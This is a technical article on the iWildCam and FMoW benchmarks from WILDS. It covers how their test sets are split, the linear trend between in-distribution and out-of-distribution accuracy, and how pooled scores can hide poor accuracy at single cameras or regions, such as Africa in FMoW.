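# Per-camera and per-region accuracy on the iWildCam and FMoW benchmarks

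## The two datasets and how they are split

iWildCam and FMoW are two image collections that machine-learning researchers use to test how well a classifier copes with pictures unlike the ones it trained on. iWildCam consists of photographs from automatic cameras in the wild, and the task is to name the animal. FMoW, short for Functional Map of the World, consists of satellite images, and the task is to say what kind of building or land use each one shows. Both belong to a benchmark of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled to study distribution shift, meaning a difference between a model's training data and the data it later has to handle. The paper went online in December 2020 and came out in conference proceedings in 2021, and its baseline scores date from then.

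A benchmark score summarizes a model's performance on tens of thousands of test images in one number. Someone who runs a single camera in a forest, or who maps schools in Africa, wants to know how well the model works there. Across many models, the score on shifted images increases linearly with the score on familiar images, which suggests that the overall score might also predict performance for a single camera or region. Whether it does depends in part on which images went into each test set and how many came from each camera or region.

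### Domains, test sets and pooled accuracy

Every image in WILDS is labeled with its domain, the source it came from. The domain is the camera in iWildCam and the combination of year and world region in FMoW, which has 80 domains (16 years times 5 regions). Koh and colleagues model the training and test data as mixtures Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is domain d's distribution over images and labels, and the weights q_d differ between training and test.

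Domain generalization is the problem of testing a model only on domains that are absent from training. In subpopulation shift, the domains stay the same and only their proportions change. iWildCam is a domain generalization problem because its test cameras are absent from training. FMoW combines both problems, since its test years are new but its five regions all appear in training.

Each dataset has two test sets. The in-distribution (ID) test set contains held-out images from the cameras or years that the model trained on. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains images from cameras not used in training, or from later years. Each dataset also has ID and OOD validation sets, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Koh and colleagues used the OOD validation set for this. They note that this choice slightly lowers their ID scores, so their tables slightly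 understate the ID–OOD gap.

| Split | iWildCam images | iWildCam source | FMoW images | FMoW years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 cameras | 76,863 | 2002–2013 |
| ID validation | 7,314 | training cameras, other days | 11,483 | 2002–2013 |
| ID test | 8,154 | training cameras, other days | 11,327 | 2002–2013 |
| OOD validation | 14,961 | 32 new cameras | 19,915 | 2013–2016 |
| OOD test | 42,791 | 48 new cameras | 22,108 | 2016–2018 |
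| Total | 203,029 | 323 cameras | 141,696 | 2002–2018 |

Pooled accuracy is the share of all images in a test set that the model classifies correctly, whatever camera or region they come from. (Koh and colleagues call it average accuracy.) It is also a weighted average of the accuracies in the separate domains:

pooled accuracy = Σ (n_d / n) × accuracy_d

where n_d is the number of test images from domain d and n is the total. The weights do a lot of work. Half of the cameras in iWildCam supplied 194 images or fewer, and a test camera with 194 images makes up less than half a percent of the OOD test set. A model could get every one of that camera's photos wrong and lose less than half a point of pooled accuracy.

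### iWildCam

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures automatically when a heat or motion sensor fires. Ecologists use camera traps to monitor animal populations and would like a classifier to sort the photos. The photos are hard to work with because nobody frames the shot, so the animal may be blurred, badly lit, behind a bush, or so close to the lens that only part of it shows (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021, *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*). Wind in the trees also sets off the sensor, and at a given location something other than an animal may have triggered as many as 70% of the photos.

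The WILDS version of iWildCam, iWildCam2020-WILDS, has 203,029 images from 323 camera traps in several countries. The Wildlife Conservation Society supplied the original images. Each image has one of 182 labels, including "empty" for photos without an animal, which covers 34% of the images. The next most common labels are ocellated turkey (8%), great curassow (6%), and impala and black-fronted duiker (4% each). The ten most common labels cover about 69% of the images, and the other 172 cover the rest.

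Given this imbalance, Koh and colleagues use macro-F1 as the main metric for ranking models. It computes an F1 score for each class and averages the scores with equal weight. A species' F1 score combines how many of its photos the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that species. They chose macro-F1 because the rare and endangered species that matter most to conservation have little effect on pooled accuracy.

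Koh and colleagues split iWildCam by camera, randomly assigning 243 of the 323 cameras to training, 32 to OOD validation and 48 to the OOD test. Cameras differ in lighting, angle, background, vegetation and which animals walk past, so a new camera changes both the look of the pictures and the mix of labels.

The ID images come from the training cameras but were taken on other days. Motion-triggered cameras shoot in bursts, and near-identical frames in both the training and test sets would make the test too easy, so Koh and colleagues kept each burst within one split. Some cameras had so few days of footage that none of it landed in the training set. They put all the footage from these cameras in the training set, so that the model has trained on every camera in the ID test set.

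The iWildCam test set also excludes images of any class absent from the training set. In that respect, testing on the 48 new cameras is easier than a real deployment, where cameras may photograph species missing from the training data.

Two features of the iWildCam labels complicate per-camera results. First, some ecologists gave every frame of a burst the same species label, even frames taken after the animal had left, while others labelled frame by frame. Koh and colleagues say this noise limits how high scores can go and affects ID and OOD images equally. Second, biologists sometimes placed several cameras at one location, and in the 2021 competition data those cameras share a location ID, according to Beery and colleagues. WILDS draws on the same source, and Koh and colleagues use "location" and "camera trap" interchangeably, so a few of the 323 "cameras" may be more than one device.

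### FMoW

Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is a 2018 collection of over a million satellite images from more than 200 countries. The WILDS version, FMoW-WILDS, uses a subset of its ordinary colour images, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels from originals that can be thousands of pixels wide. Each image belongs to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge or educational institution, and to one of five regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. In the original task, a model received a series of images of the same place over time. Koh and colleagues simplified this by treating each image as a separate example.

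FMoW is split by date. The year ranges in the table share end points, but the periods do not overlap. Training images date from before 2013, OOD validation images from 2013 to 2015, and OOD test images from 2016 onwards. Training, validation and test images also come from different coordinates. The ID and OOD parts of the test set may share locations, but at different dates. An OOD test image therefore shows a new location in a region that the training set covers, at a later date than any training image.

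All five regions appear in every split, so the shift between regions is a change in proportions, while the shift in time brings in new data. Africa and Oceania have the fewest images. Because of this imbalance, Koh and colleagues chose worst-region accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the five regions, as the main metric. A model for global monitoring should do equally well everywhere, but a pooled score can be high because of the data-rich regions alone.

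The WILDS paper's overview of its ten datasets lists 523,846 examples for FMoW, which is the size of the original collection in its colour version, before Koh and colleagues cut it down. The five splits that models train and test on contain only 141,696 examples in total.

### What a gap between ID and OOD scores can mean

A model may score lower on the OOD test set because it handles unfamiliar sources badly or because the OOD images are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat heads, which are harder to pick out in regions where the crop is dense, so a detector would do worse there even if it had trained only on images from those regions. Comparing ID and OOD test scores alone does not separate these two causes.

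For FMoW they added a "mixed-to-test" comparison. They retrained the model on a training set of the same size, half from 2002–2013 and half from 2013–2018, and scored it on the same OOD test images. If the retrained model does much better, the images were not too hard in themselves, and the shift caused the original model's poor performance.

iWildCam has no such check. Koh and colleagues argue that with so many cameras, assigned at random, the new ones should be about as difficult as the old. That is a fair argument about averages. It is weaker for 48 test cameras of very uneven size, and they concede that cameras vary substantially and leave the mixed-to-test comparison to future work.

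### The four baseline training methods

Koh and colleagues trained models on each dataset in four ways. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over the training images without using domain labels. CORAL adds a penalty for differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty when the best linear classifier on top of those features differs between domains. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss on the training domain where it is currently highest.

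The effect of these methods depends on how domains are defined. For iWildCam, each camera was a domain. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues used the year, so Group DRO's objective targeted the worst year and did not account for region. This is easy to miss in the FMoW tables, where the headline metric is worst-region accuracy and Group DRO sounds like the method designed to raise it.

CORAL and IRM also draw training images evenly from the domains, so a camera with a handful of photos counts as much as one with thousands. On FMoW, the search over settings selected the weakest penalty tested for each method, which suggests that both ended up close to ordinary training with evenly sampled years.

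The networks, a ResNet-50 for iWildCam and a DenseNet-121 for FMoW, were standard for the time and had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. Koh and colleagues ran each method three times from different random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much a score varies with retraining, not how much it would vary with a different draw of 48 cameras.

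### Later papers that describe the splits differently

Some later papers use these datasets under the WILDS name but describe them inconsistently with the WILDS paper. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a study of adapting pretrained models without losing robustness, describes FMoW as spanning 62 countries between 2014 and 2017, with over 340,000 training images from 45 countries and an OOD test set of about 72,000 images from 17 held-out countries and later dates.

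The WILDS paper contradicts nearly all of this. Its FMoW splits total 141,696 images. Its training images all predate 2013, so a dataset that began in 2014 would contain none of them. The rule for splitting the images does not use country. The figure of 62 countries may be a mistake, since 62 is the number of land-use categories and the source collection covers more than 200 countries. Whether countries are held out matters a great deal for any claim about regions. If they were, a low score in Africa could mean that the model had never trained on the African countries in the test set, but the official split does not deliberately withhold any countries.

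For iWildCam, Yuan and colleagues give about 201,399 training images from 323 locations and 60,029 test images from 91 held-out locations. In WILDS, 323 is the total number of cameras, and 80 of those are in the OOD validation and test sets. The confusion probably comes from the Kaggle competition that Beery and colleagues describe, which has 203,314 training images from 323 locations and 60,214 test images from 91. The location counts match exactly, and the image counts differ by less than one percent. Koh and colleagues did not use the competition's hidden test set, which was not public when they built the benchmark. They took all five of their splits from the competition's training data.

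In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say they follow the official WILDS splits, but they list 323,847 images for iWildCam and 470,386 for FMoW. The WILDS totals are 203,029 and 141,696. Their iWildCam training set alone, at 204,888 images, would be larger than the entire WILDS version of iWildCam.

The WILDS description of the splits is therefore correct. It is harder to say whether the two later papers used other data or described the official data wrongly. An error of description is plausible because the WILDS software package loads and divides the data automatically. Zhang and colleagues' FMoW results also suggest such an error. With ordinary training and the same type of network, they report a pooled accuracy of 52.31% on the shifted test set, close to the 53.0% of Koh and colleagues, and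 a training set nearly five times as large would probably have made a bigger difference. The same comparison for iWildCam, 77.51% against 71.6%, is inconclusive because the training settings differed and Koh and colleagues' score varied by 2.5 points between runs. Yuan and colleagues' results can't be checked this way because they adapted CLIP models, which are pretrained on images with captions and which Koh and colleagues did not test.

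## The linear trend between familiar and shifted test data

Before 2021, theory gave little help in predicting a model's accuracy on a new camera or in a later year. The standard result limits the difference between a model's accuracies on two distributions to some measure of the distance between them. If the distributions are far apart, this bound allows almost any accuracy on the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that trained models' accuracies vary much less than the bound allows. On several shifts, including those in FMoW and iWildCam, a model's ID accuracy predicts its OOD accuracy well, even where the OOD accuracy is much lower.

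### Measuring the trend

Miller and colleagues train many models on one training set. The models differ in architecture, random seed, optimizer settings, length of training and number of training images. Most are neural networks, but some are older methods, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, that work directly on the pixels. The researchers score each model on the ID and OOD test sets, plot it as a point with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line through the points. Across all their datasets, they train about 3,000 models and run about 100,000 evaluations.

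Both axes use the probit scale, which places an accuracy p at Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% sits at 0, 84% at 1 and 97.7% at 2. The scale stretches the two ends, so the step from 97% to 98% takes up about seven times as much of the axis as the step from 50% to 51%. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so on ordinary axes a straight line could hold only over a limited range. On probit axes the trend is

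Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in OOD scores across models that the line explains. The probit scale improves it modestly. On new test sets that other researchers collected to imitate the photo benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, R² is 0.98 on ordinary axes and rounds to 1.0 on probit axes.

Training for longer, changing the settings or adding more images of the same kind moves a model along the line. The line is therefore a useful baseline. A training method that improves robustness beyond what better ID performance brings should produce a model above the line, and Miller and colleagues recommend that papers on robustness show this in a scatter plot.

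The linear trend is an empirical fact about the models that people train, not a mathematical necessity. Models that nobody would deploy can depart from it. Suppose, for example, that a good model answers a random half of the images and guesses at random on the rest. As the share of guesses grows, accuracy on both test sets falls towards chance along a path that is straight on ordinary axes but curved on probit axes, and the mixtures land above the trend.

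The linear trend does not hold for every shift. Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, consists of tissue images from several hospitals, with one hospital held out for the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, OOD accuracy ranges from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95%.

### A Gaussian model of the trend

Miller and colleagues use a toy problem to show how a line can arise. It has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and each example is a point in d-dimensional space. The points of one class form a round Gaussian cloud of width σ around a centre μ, and those of the other form an identical cloud around −μ. The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the width from σ to γσ. So α describes how much of the original signal remains, γ describes how much noisier the data become, and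 β describes how far the centre moves in a direction unrelated to the original task.

The models are linear classifiers, each with a weight vector θ. On the original data, a classifier's accuracy on the probit scale is

m = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)

On the shifted data it is

(α/γ) × m + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, so it gives the slope of a line. The remaining term depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term is small. By the theorem, a classifier lies within (β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d) of the line with probability at least 1 − δ, and this bound shrinks as d grows.

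In the simulation, d is 100,000, α is 0.7, β is 0.5, γ is 1 and σ is about 0.03. The slope is then 0.7, so a model at 84% on the original data should score about 76% on the shifted data, and a model at 97.7% should score about 92%. For any one classifier, the bound at the 95% level is about 0.14 probit units, or at most five percentage points. Nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the theorem does not cover them.

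Everything rests on the assumption that Δ is independent of θ. A model that has seen only the original data satisfies it automatically if the shift really is a random draw. Miller and colleagues describe several ways to break it or the other assumptions:

- Someone who knows the models can choose the shift to hurt one of them. In a simulation, they picked a classifier and set Δ to point against its weights with a length of only 0.03. By the formula above, this costs the classifier nearly half a probit unit, enough to turn 76% into 59%.
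- Pretraining on other data can carry information about Δ into the model, which may lift it above the line.
- The noise can change shape as well as size. When they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images themselves, it rose to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

The independence assumption is strong for camera traps. If many models learn to use the background as a clue to the species, some more than others, then a new camera shifts the data along a direction in which the models' weights already differ systematically. The theorem does not cover that case. It also concerns accuracy on two balanced classes, whereas iWildCam has 182 labels whose frequencies change from camera to camera. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot predict which real datasets will show a line.

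### The fit on FMoW

FMoW shows one of the cleaner linear trends on real data. Across 162 models, a linear fit of OOD accuracy to ID accuracy has an R² of 0.984. Miller and colleagues excluded models below 10% accuracy to reduce noise. The fit is about as tight on the OOD validation set, and also when worst-region accuracy is on the vertical axis.

They then varied one thing at a time for random forests, simple random-features classifiers and ResNets. They changed the settings, cut the training set to between 1,000 and 50,000 images, and scored the ResNets after each of 70 passes through the data. The models stayed on the same line for pooled accuracy, with R² above 0.99.

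Pretraining did not move models off the line either. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better on both test sets, but only by as much as the line predicts. CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned web images, also stayed on the line when Miller and colleagues trained only a final layer on FMoW. The same method put models above the line on CIFAR-10. They suggest the difference may arise because the web contains many pictures of cats and trucks but relatively few satellite images like those in FMoW.

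They conjecture that for models trained only on the ID data with ordinary training (ERM), the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point. They list FMoW among the shifts where they expect this to hold, and describe their experiments as evidence rather than proof.

An R² of 0.984 is a little less impressive than it sounds, because R² depends on how widely the models' scores vary. The FMoW models range from random forests on raw pixels to modern networks, and any line that captures this broad ordering will have a high R². A model's typical distance from the line is √(1 − R²) times the spread of the models' OOD scores.

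| Test | Score | Models | R² | Typical distance from the line, as a share of the models' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | pooled accuracy | 162 | 0.984 | 13% |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | macro-F1 | 66 | 0.881 | 34% |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | macro-F1 | 63 | 0.536 | 68% |

If the OOD scores of the FMoW models had a standard deviation of, say, half a probit unit, a typical model's OOD accuracy would be about 2.5 points off the line. The line would then be accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not much use for choosing between two good networks whose ID scores differ by one point.

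### The fit on iWildCam

Both axes of the iWildCam plot show macro-F1, because Miller and colleagues followed the WILDS convention. People often cite the result as a trend in accuracy, as the paper's title suggests, and the caption of its main figure describes every panel as a plot of accuracies. The line relates an average over species on familiar cameras to the same average on new cameras, so it can't be used to work out how the share of correctly classified photos changes. No theorem supports the linear trend in macro-F1, since the Gaussian argument is about accuracy.

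The scores also come from a cleaned test set. Some frames are labelled with an animal that has already left the view. To reduce this noise, Miller and colleagues used MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in camera-trap images. They kept a test frame only if its label was "empty" or MegaDetector had found an animal in it with a confidence of at least 0.95. They trained the models on the usual data, including the mislabelled frames.

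The filter reportedly raised R² by only one or two points, but it changes what the scores measure. Besides mislabelled frames, it removes frames in which an animal is present but the detector was unsure. These are probably among the hardest pictures, showing the blurred, distant or half-hidden animals that real cameras often capture. Macro-F1 figures from this plot are therefore not directly comparable with those in the WILDS baseline tables, which use the full test set.

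Even after filtering, the trend is much looser than on FMoW, and it depends on choices that made no difference there.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet follow one line and networks trained from scratch follow another, so the paper gives two R² values, 0.881 and 0.536. With only 63 models, the lower value is uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.69, and that generously assumes the models are independent. Miller and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that ImageNet photos help with a new camera angle because they show objects from many viewpoints, whereas all satellite images are taken from straight overhead.

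Weight decay is a common training setting that penalizes large weights. Miller and colleagues trained ten architectures with several learning rates and three values of weight decay. Among the pretrained networks, those with some weight decay appear to lie above the line for those with none, so the setting changes the relation between the two scores. For networks trained from scratch, the measurement error in macro-F1 is too large to tell whether the same is true. The networks with the best scores on both test sets used no weight decay, so these results don't show that using it is the better choice.

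The largest change came from the ID test set. Version 1.0 of the WILDS iWildCam data randomly assigned photos from the training cameras to the training set or the ID test set. This split bursts between the two sets, so many ID test photos had near-copies in the training set. The relation between ID and OOD scores is far weaker on that version. The pretrained networks form a nearly vertical band because almost all have high ID scores, while their OOD scores vary widely. When every model does well on near-copies of its training photos, the ID score no longer separates the good models from the bad ones.

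The current version, 2.0, splits the photos by date, and the linear trend appears. The OOD test is of the same kind in both versions. The two experiments also differed in image size, some training settings and the use of the filter, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split is the main reason the results differ. They add that some near-duplicates remain in version 2.0, especially empty frames from the same camera at a similar time of day, and leave open whether these explain part of the remaining scatter.

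All this makes the iWildCam line a weaker basis for prediction than the FMoW line. Using the iWildCam line requires knowing the dataset version, whether the network was pretrained, and its weight decay. Even then, it gives only a predicted species average over filtered photos pooled from 48 cameras.

### From a pooled line to one camera or region

Suppose that the line holds perfectly for pooled OOD accuracy. How much does this tell us about one part of the test set?

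Let the part be a share w of the test images. If the model's accuracy is a on that part and b on everything else, pooled accuracy is

A = w × a + (1 − w) × b

The line fixes the overall accuracy A for a given ID score, but the accuracy a on one part of the test set and the accuracy b on the rest can vary as long as wa + (1 − w)b = A, where w is the part's share of the images. Since b must lie between 0 and 1, a must lie between (A − 1 + w)/w and A/w. If A is 53%, roughly the WILDS baseline on FMoW, a part that makes up 60% of the images must have an accuracy between 22% and 88%. A part smaller than 47% of the test set could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

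Real models are not that extreme, but the same arithmetic applies to comparisons between models, where that freedom matters more. Suppose a new model has a better ID score and the line correctly predicts a gain of 2 points in pooled OOD accuracy. A region with a tenth of the images could lose 10 points while the rest gain a little over 3, and the pooled gain would still be 2 points. The pooled gain guarantees only that some part of the test set gained at least 2 points, and the line does not show which part.

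An iWildCam camera of median size contributes so little to the pooled score that even a collapse in its accuracy would barely move the model's point on the scatter plot.

The iWildCam trend uses macro-F1, which can't be written as a weighted sum of per-camera accuracies because each species' F1 combines photos from every camera that recorded it. A camera with thousands of empty frames and common animals may have little influence on the score, while one that took most of the test photos of a rare animal can have a large effect. A camera's accuracy therefore can't be recovered from the macro-F1 line.

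Each camera or region may still have a trend of its own. Under the Gaussian model, each new domain could have its own α and γ, and so its own slope. If every region had a line like this, the pooled scores would also fall close to a line, but a pooled line does not show that each region has a line, or that the regions share one. Finding a region's slope and offset requires plotting the same models' scores on that region's images.

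Even this plot may be hard to interpret for a single camera. Miller and colleagues suspected that the scatter on Camelyon17 came partly from test images that resemble each other, because the OOD test set contains tissue from only ten slides. They tested this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 by scoring models on test sets of constant size, each made of many altered copies of a few original photos per class. The linear fit was very poor with one or two photos per class, and R² rose from 0.66 with the fewest distinct photos to 0.94 with the most. Camera-trap data is similar, with one background, the same few animals and long bursts of images. A loose trend at one camera would therefore be weak evidence that the models differ in how they handle it.

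### Subsets where the trend bends or reverses

The arithmetic shows only that a pooled line could hide a part of the test data where better models do worse. Two later papers report such parts, though neither includes results on FMoW or iWildCam.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied a simple case with two subpopulations, which make up 90% and 10% of the training data but equal shares of the OOD test set. For each dataset they trained 500 models and plotted accuracy on the majority against accuracy on the minority. The points lay close to a curve they call a "moon shape". On some datasets, part of the curve slopes downward, so models in that part with higher majority accuracy have lower minority accuracy.

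Liang and colleagues attribute the bend to spurious correlations, in which a feature occurs with a label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. If most cats in the training photos are indoors and most dogs outdoors, a model can improve its accuracy on the majority by treating a sofa as evidence of a cat, but it then fails on cats in gardens. To test this explanation, they strengthened the correlation between the label and the irrelevant feature while holding the number of training images at 10,000 and the class balance constant, and the curve bent more.

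Liang and colleagues used MetaShift, Waterbirds, PACS, OfficeHome and two variants of a reduced CIFAR-10. The relation stayed curved even on probit axes for MetaShift, Waterbirds and one CIFAR variant, all of which contain a spurious correlation. It became straight on those axes for the other three, where the minority is merely rare, consistent with Miller and colleagues' results. Liang and colleagues therefore say that their work extends the linear trend and does not contradict the earlier findings.

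The regions of FMoW are subpopulations in the same sense, and iWildCam has an obvious candidate for a spurious correlation, since each training camera pairs a fixed background with its own mix of species. Whether the trend bends on either dataset has to be tested. The experiments of Liang and colleagues suggest that a bend would be hard to see in pooled scores. The minority makes up half of their OOD test set, so its decline shows up clearly, but a region with a few percent of the images would hardly affect the pooled line.

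In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce OODSelect, a method that does not require the subpopulations to be known in advance. They train hundreds or thousands of models and record which ones classify each OOD test image correctly. An optimizer then searches for the subset of a given size that minimizes the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. To guard against chance results, they choose the subset with one group of models and measure the correlation on others.

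A correlation below −0.3 counts as a reversal, meaning that models with better ID scores tend to do worse on the subset. Every dataset tested had reversed subsets, though their sizes vary a great deal.

| Dataset | OOD test data | OOD examples | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | scans from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (WILDS) | online comments, by demographic group | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
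| Camelyon17 (WILDS), hospital 5 | tissue slides | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS | photos from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS), hospital 4 | tissue slides | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | photos from another camera-trap location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole OOD test set and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. PACS is close to a negative result, since the correlation reverses only in a subset as small as 6%.

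Terra Incognita is the dataset on the list most similar to iWildCam. Its models train on photos from three camera-trap locations, and the OOD test uses a fourth, L46. Over all 6,122 photos, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.89, which is some evidence that a trend can hold at a single unseen location, though this is only one location with ten classes. OODSelect found a subset of 1,000 photos where the correlation is −0.77. The examples that Salaudeen and colleagues show from this subset include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the photos left out look more like the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. If the pattern is real, picking the model with the best ID score would improve accuracy on daytime photos at L46 and reduce it on some of the night-time ones.

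Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls for these subsets. Random subsets keep the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images have a correlation near zero, so image difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal also persists, though more weakly, when the models used to select the subset and the models evaluated on it come from different architecture families.

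Still, the optimizer picks the images because the better models get them wrong. This shows that a pooled trend can contain a reversal, but not that the reversal falls on any group a user would recognize, such as one camera or one region. Salaudeen and colleagues linked the X-ray subset to patient attributes, including sex, race and certain conditions of the lung lining. For the photo datasets, they used language and vision models to describe what set the subsets apart, but they concede that the descriptions were inconsistent.

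Label errors are a further problem for camera traps that the controls do not resolve. If a frame is still labelled "impala" after the impala has left, a good model that classifies it as empty is marked wrong, while a poor model that guesses "impala" from the background is marked right. A search for images on which better models do worse would tend to collect such frames. These errors are common in iWildCam, so a subset on which the trend reverses might reflect the labels rather than the models, unless the researchers first filter the frames as Miller and colleagues did.

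Salaudeen and colleagues also discuss an objection to their whole approach, credited to Wenzel and colleagues (2022), that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps across the full range of new data. On this view, a feature that raises accuracy on most new cameras is a good feature, even if it fails on some photos. They answer that a real-world benchmark can carry the same bias in its training and test data, so a model that relies on the bias looks robust while failing the people or cases that don't fit. Which side is right depends on what the user needs. An agency that adds up counts over hundreds of cameras can reasonably care about the total, but a ranger with one camera has no others to offset its errors.

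In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of pooling, but in the abstract for the NeurIPS proceedings they write only that it "can be" one. Their evidence supports the milder wording better. For FMoW and iWildCam, one can check this more directly than with an optimizer's search by scoring the models on each region and each camera separately, because every image comes with the name of its region or the number of its camera.

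## Accuracy by world region in FMoW

Koh and colleagues reported their baseline networks' accuracy in each of FMoW's five regions. On images from the training years, the networks were more accurate in Africa than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 and 2017, they were far less accurate in Africa than in any other region. The accuracies pooled across regions, 59.7% on the ID test set and 53.0% on the OOD test set, do not show this reversal.

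### Regional and worst-region accuracy

A model's accuracy in region r is

accuracy_r = (test images from region r that the model classifies correctly) / n_r

where n_r is the number of test images from that region. Worst-region accuracy is the smallest of the five results:

worst-region accuracy = min(accuracy_Africa, accuracy_Americas, accuracy_Asia, accuracy_Europe, accuracy_Oceania)

The region with the lowest accuracy can differ between test sets, and the worst-region score alone doesn't identify it. This is seldom a problem on the OOD test set, where Miller and colleagues report that the lowest region is generally Africa. On the ID test set, the baseline's accuracy is lowest in Europe and only slightly higher in Asia.

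Koh and colleagues trained each baseline three times, so worst-region accuracy can be calculated in two ways. The first is to find each network's lowest regional accuracy and average the three. The second is to average each region's accuracy over the three networks and take the lowest average. The first method can never give a higher number than the second. Koh and colleagues appear to have used the first, since they report an ID worst-region accuracy of 58.3%, while the lowest regional average is 58.4%, for Europe. Presumably Asia scored below Europe in at least one of the three runs. On the OOD test set both methods give 32.3%, because Africa is so far behind the other regions.

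The accuracy for Africa is still pooled across 62 categories of land use, two years of images and a whole continent. Someone who maps schools in Kenya would need accuracy broken down by category and country, which the regional table doesn't provide.

### The 2021 baseline in each region

The table shows DenseNet-121 results for ordinary training (ERM) from the final version of the WILDS paper (July 2021), with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

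| Region | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Change in points | Change in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9 (1.19) | 55.4 (0.95) | −3.5 | −0.09 |
| Europe | 58.4 (0.81) | 55.6 (0.53) | −2.8 | −0.07 |
| Africa | 69.1 (2.64) | 32.3 (1.25) | −36.8 | −0.96 |
| Americas | 61.4 (0.35) | 55.7 (0.48) | −5.7 | −0.15 |
| Oceania | 69.9 (0.53) | 59.1 (0.85) | −10.8 | −0.29 |
| All images (pooled) | 59.7 (0.65) | 53.0 (0.55) | −6.7 | −0.17 |
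| Worst region, as reported | 58.3 (0.92) | 32.3 (1.25) | −26.0 | −0.67 |

On the ID test set, the networks classified about 70% of African images correctly, nearly the same rate as in Oceania and almost eight percentage points higher than in the Americas. On the OOD test set, they classified less than a third of African images correctly. The other baseline methods, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, produced the same reversal.

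Asia, Europe and the Americas, the three regions with the most data, lose 3 to 6 points of accuracy and end up within 0.3 points of each other. The pooled OOD score of 53.0% is a fair, slightly low estimate for each of these regions, but it is about 21 points too high for Africa.

In Koh and colleagues' table, accuracy in Oceania falls from 69.9% to 59.1%, the second-largest fall of the five regions, although they write that the baselines "do not suffer a drop in performance in Oceania". They probably mean that Oceania doesn't fall below the other regions, which is true, since it has the highest OOD accuracy.

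### Which drop to quote for Africa

Koh and colleagues report a 26.0-point drop in worst-region accuracy and add that the model performs much worse in Africa than in other regions. Accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8 points. The reported drop is smaller because it is the difference between the lowest regional ID accuracy, which comes mostly from Europe, and Africa's OOD accuracy. It therefore compares African images from later years with European images from earlier ones.

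The 26.0-point figure measures how far the lowest regional accuracy fell, which matters to someone who has promised a minimum accuracy in every region. It is of little use to a person working in Africa, because accuracy there was not close to the lowest on the ID test set.

In their scatter plots of the linear trend, Miller and colleagues plot worst-region OOD accuracy against pooled ID accuracy. The baseline network's point would pair 59.7% ID accuracy with 32.3% OOD accuracy, a gap of 27.4 points. The plot doesn't include Africa's own ID accuracy, 69.1%. A tight linear trend can therefore show that models' OOD accuracy in Africa is closely related to their pooled ID accuracy, but not how much accuracy a model loses in Africa.

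Since a point counts for more near 0% or 100%, the drops are worth comparing on the probit scale too. For Africa and the Americas the conversion gives:

- Africa goes from Φ⁻¹(0.691) = 0.50 to Φ⁻¹(0.323) = −0.46, a drop of 0.96.
- The Americas go from Φ⁻¹(0.614) = 0.29 to Φ⁻¹(0.557) = 0.14, a drop of 0.15.

Africa's drop is about 6.5 times that of the Americas in both percentage points and probit units. The ratios agree because all four scores lie between 32% and 70%, where the probit scale is nearly linear and one percentage point equals about 0.025 to 0.028 probit units. The conversion still rules out starting accuracy as the only reason Africa's drop looks large.

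Each network contributes a single point to a region's plot, so this table can't show whether Africa's points fall on a line or what its slope would be. However, Africa and the Americas can't share a line with a positive slope, because the network scored higher in Africa than in the Americas on the ID test set but 23.4 points lower OOD.

### Pooled accuracy as a weighted sum

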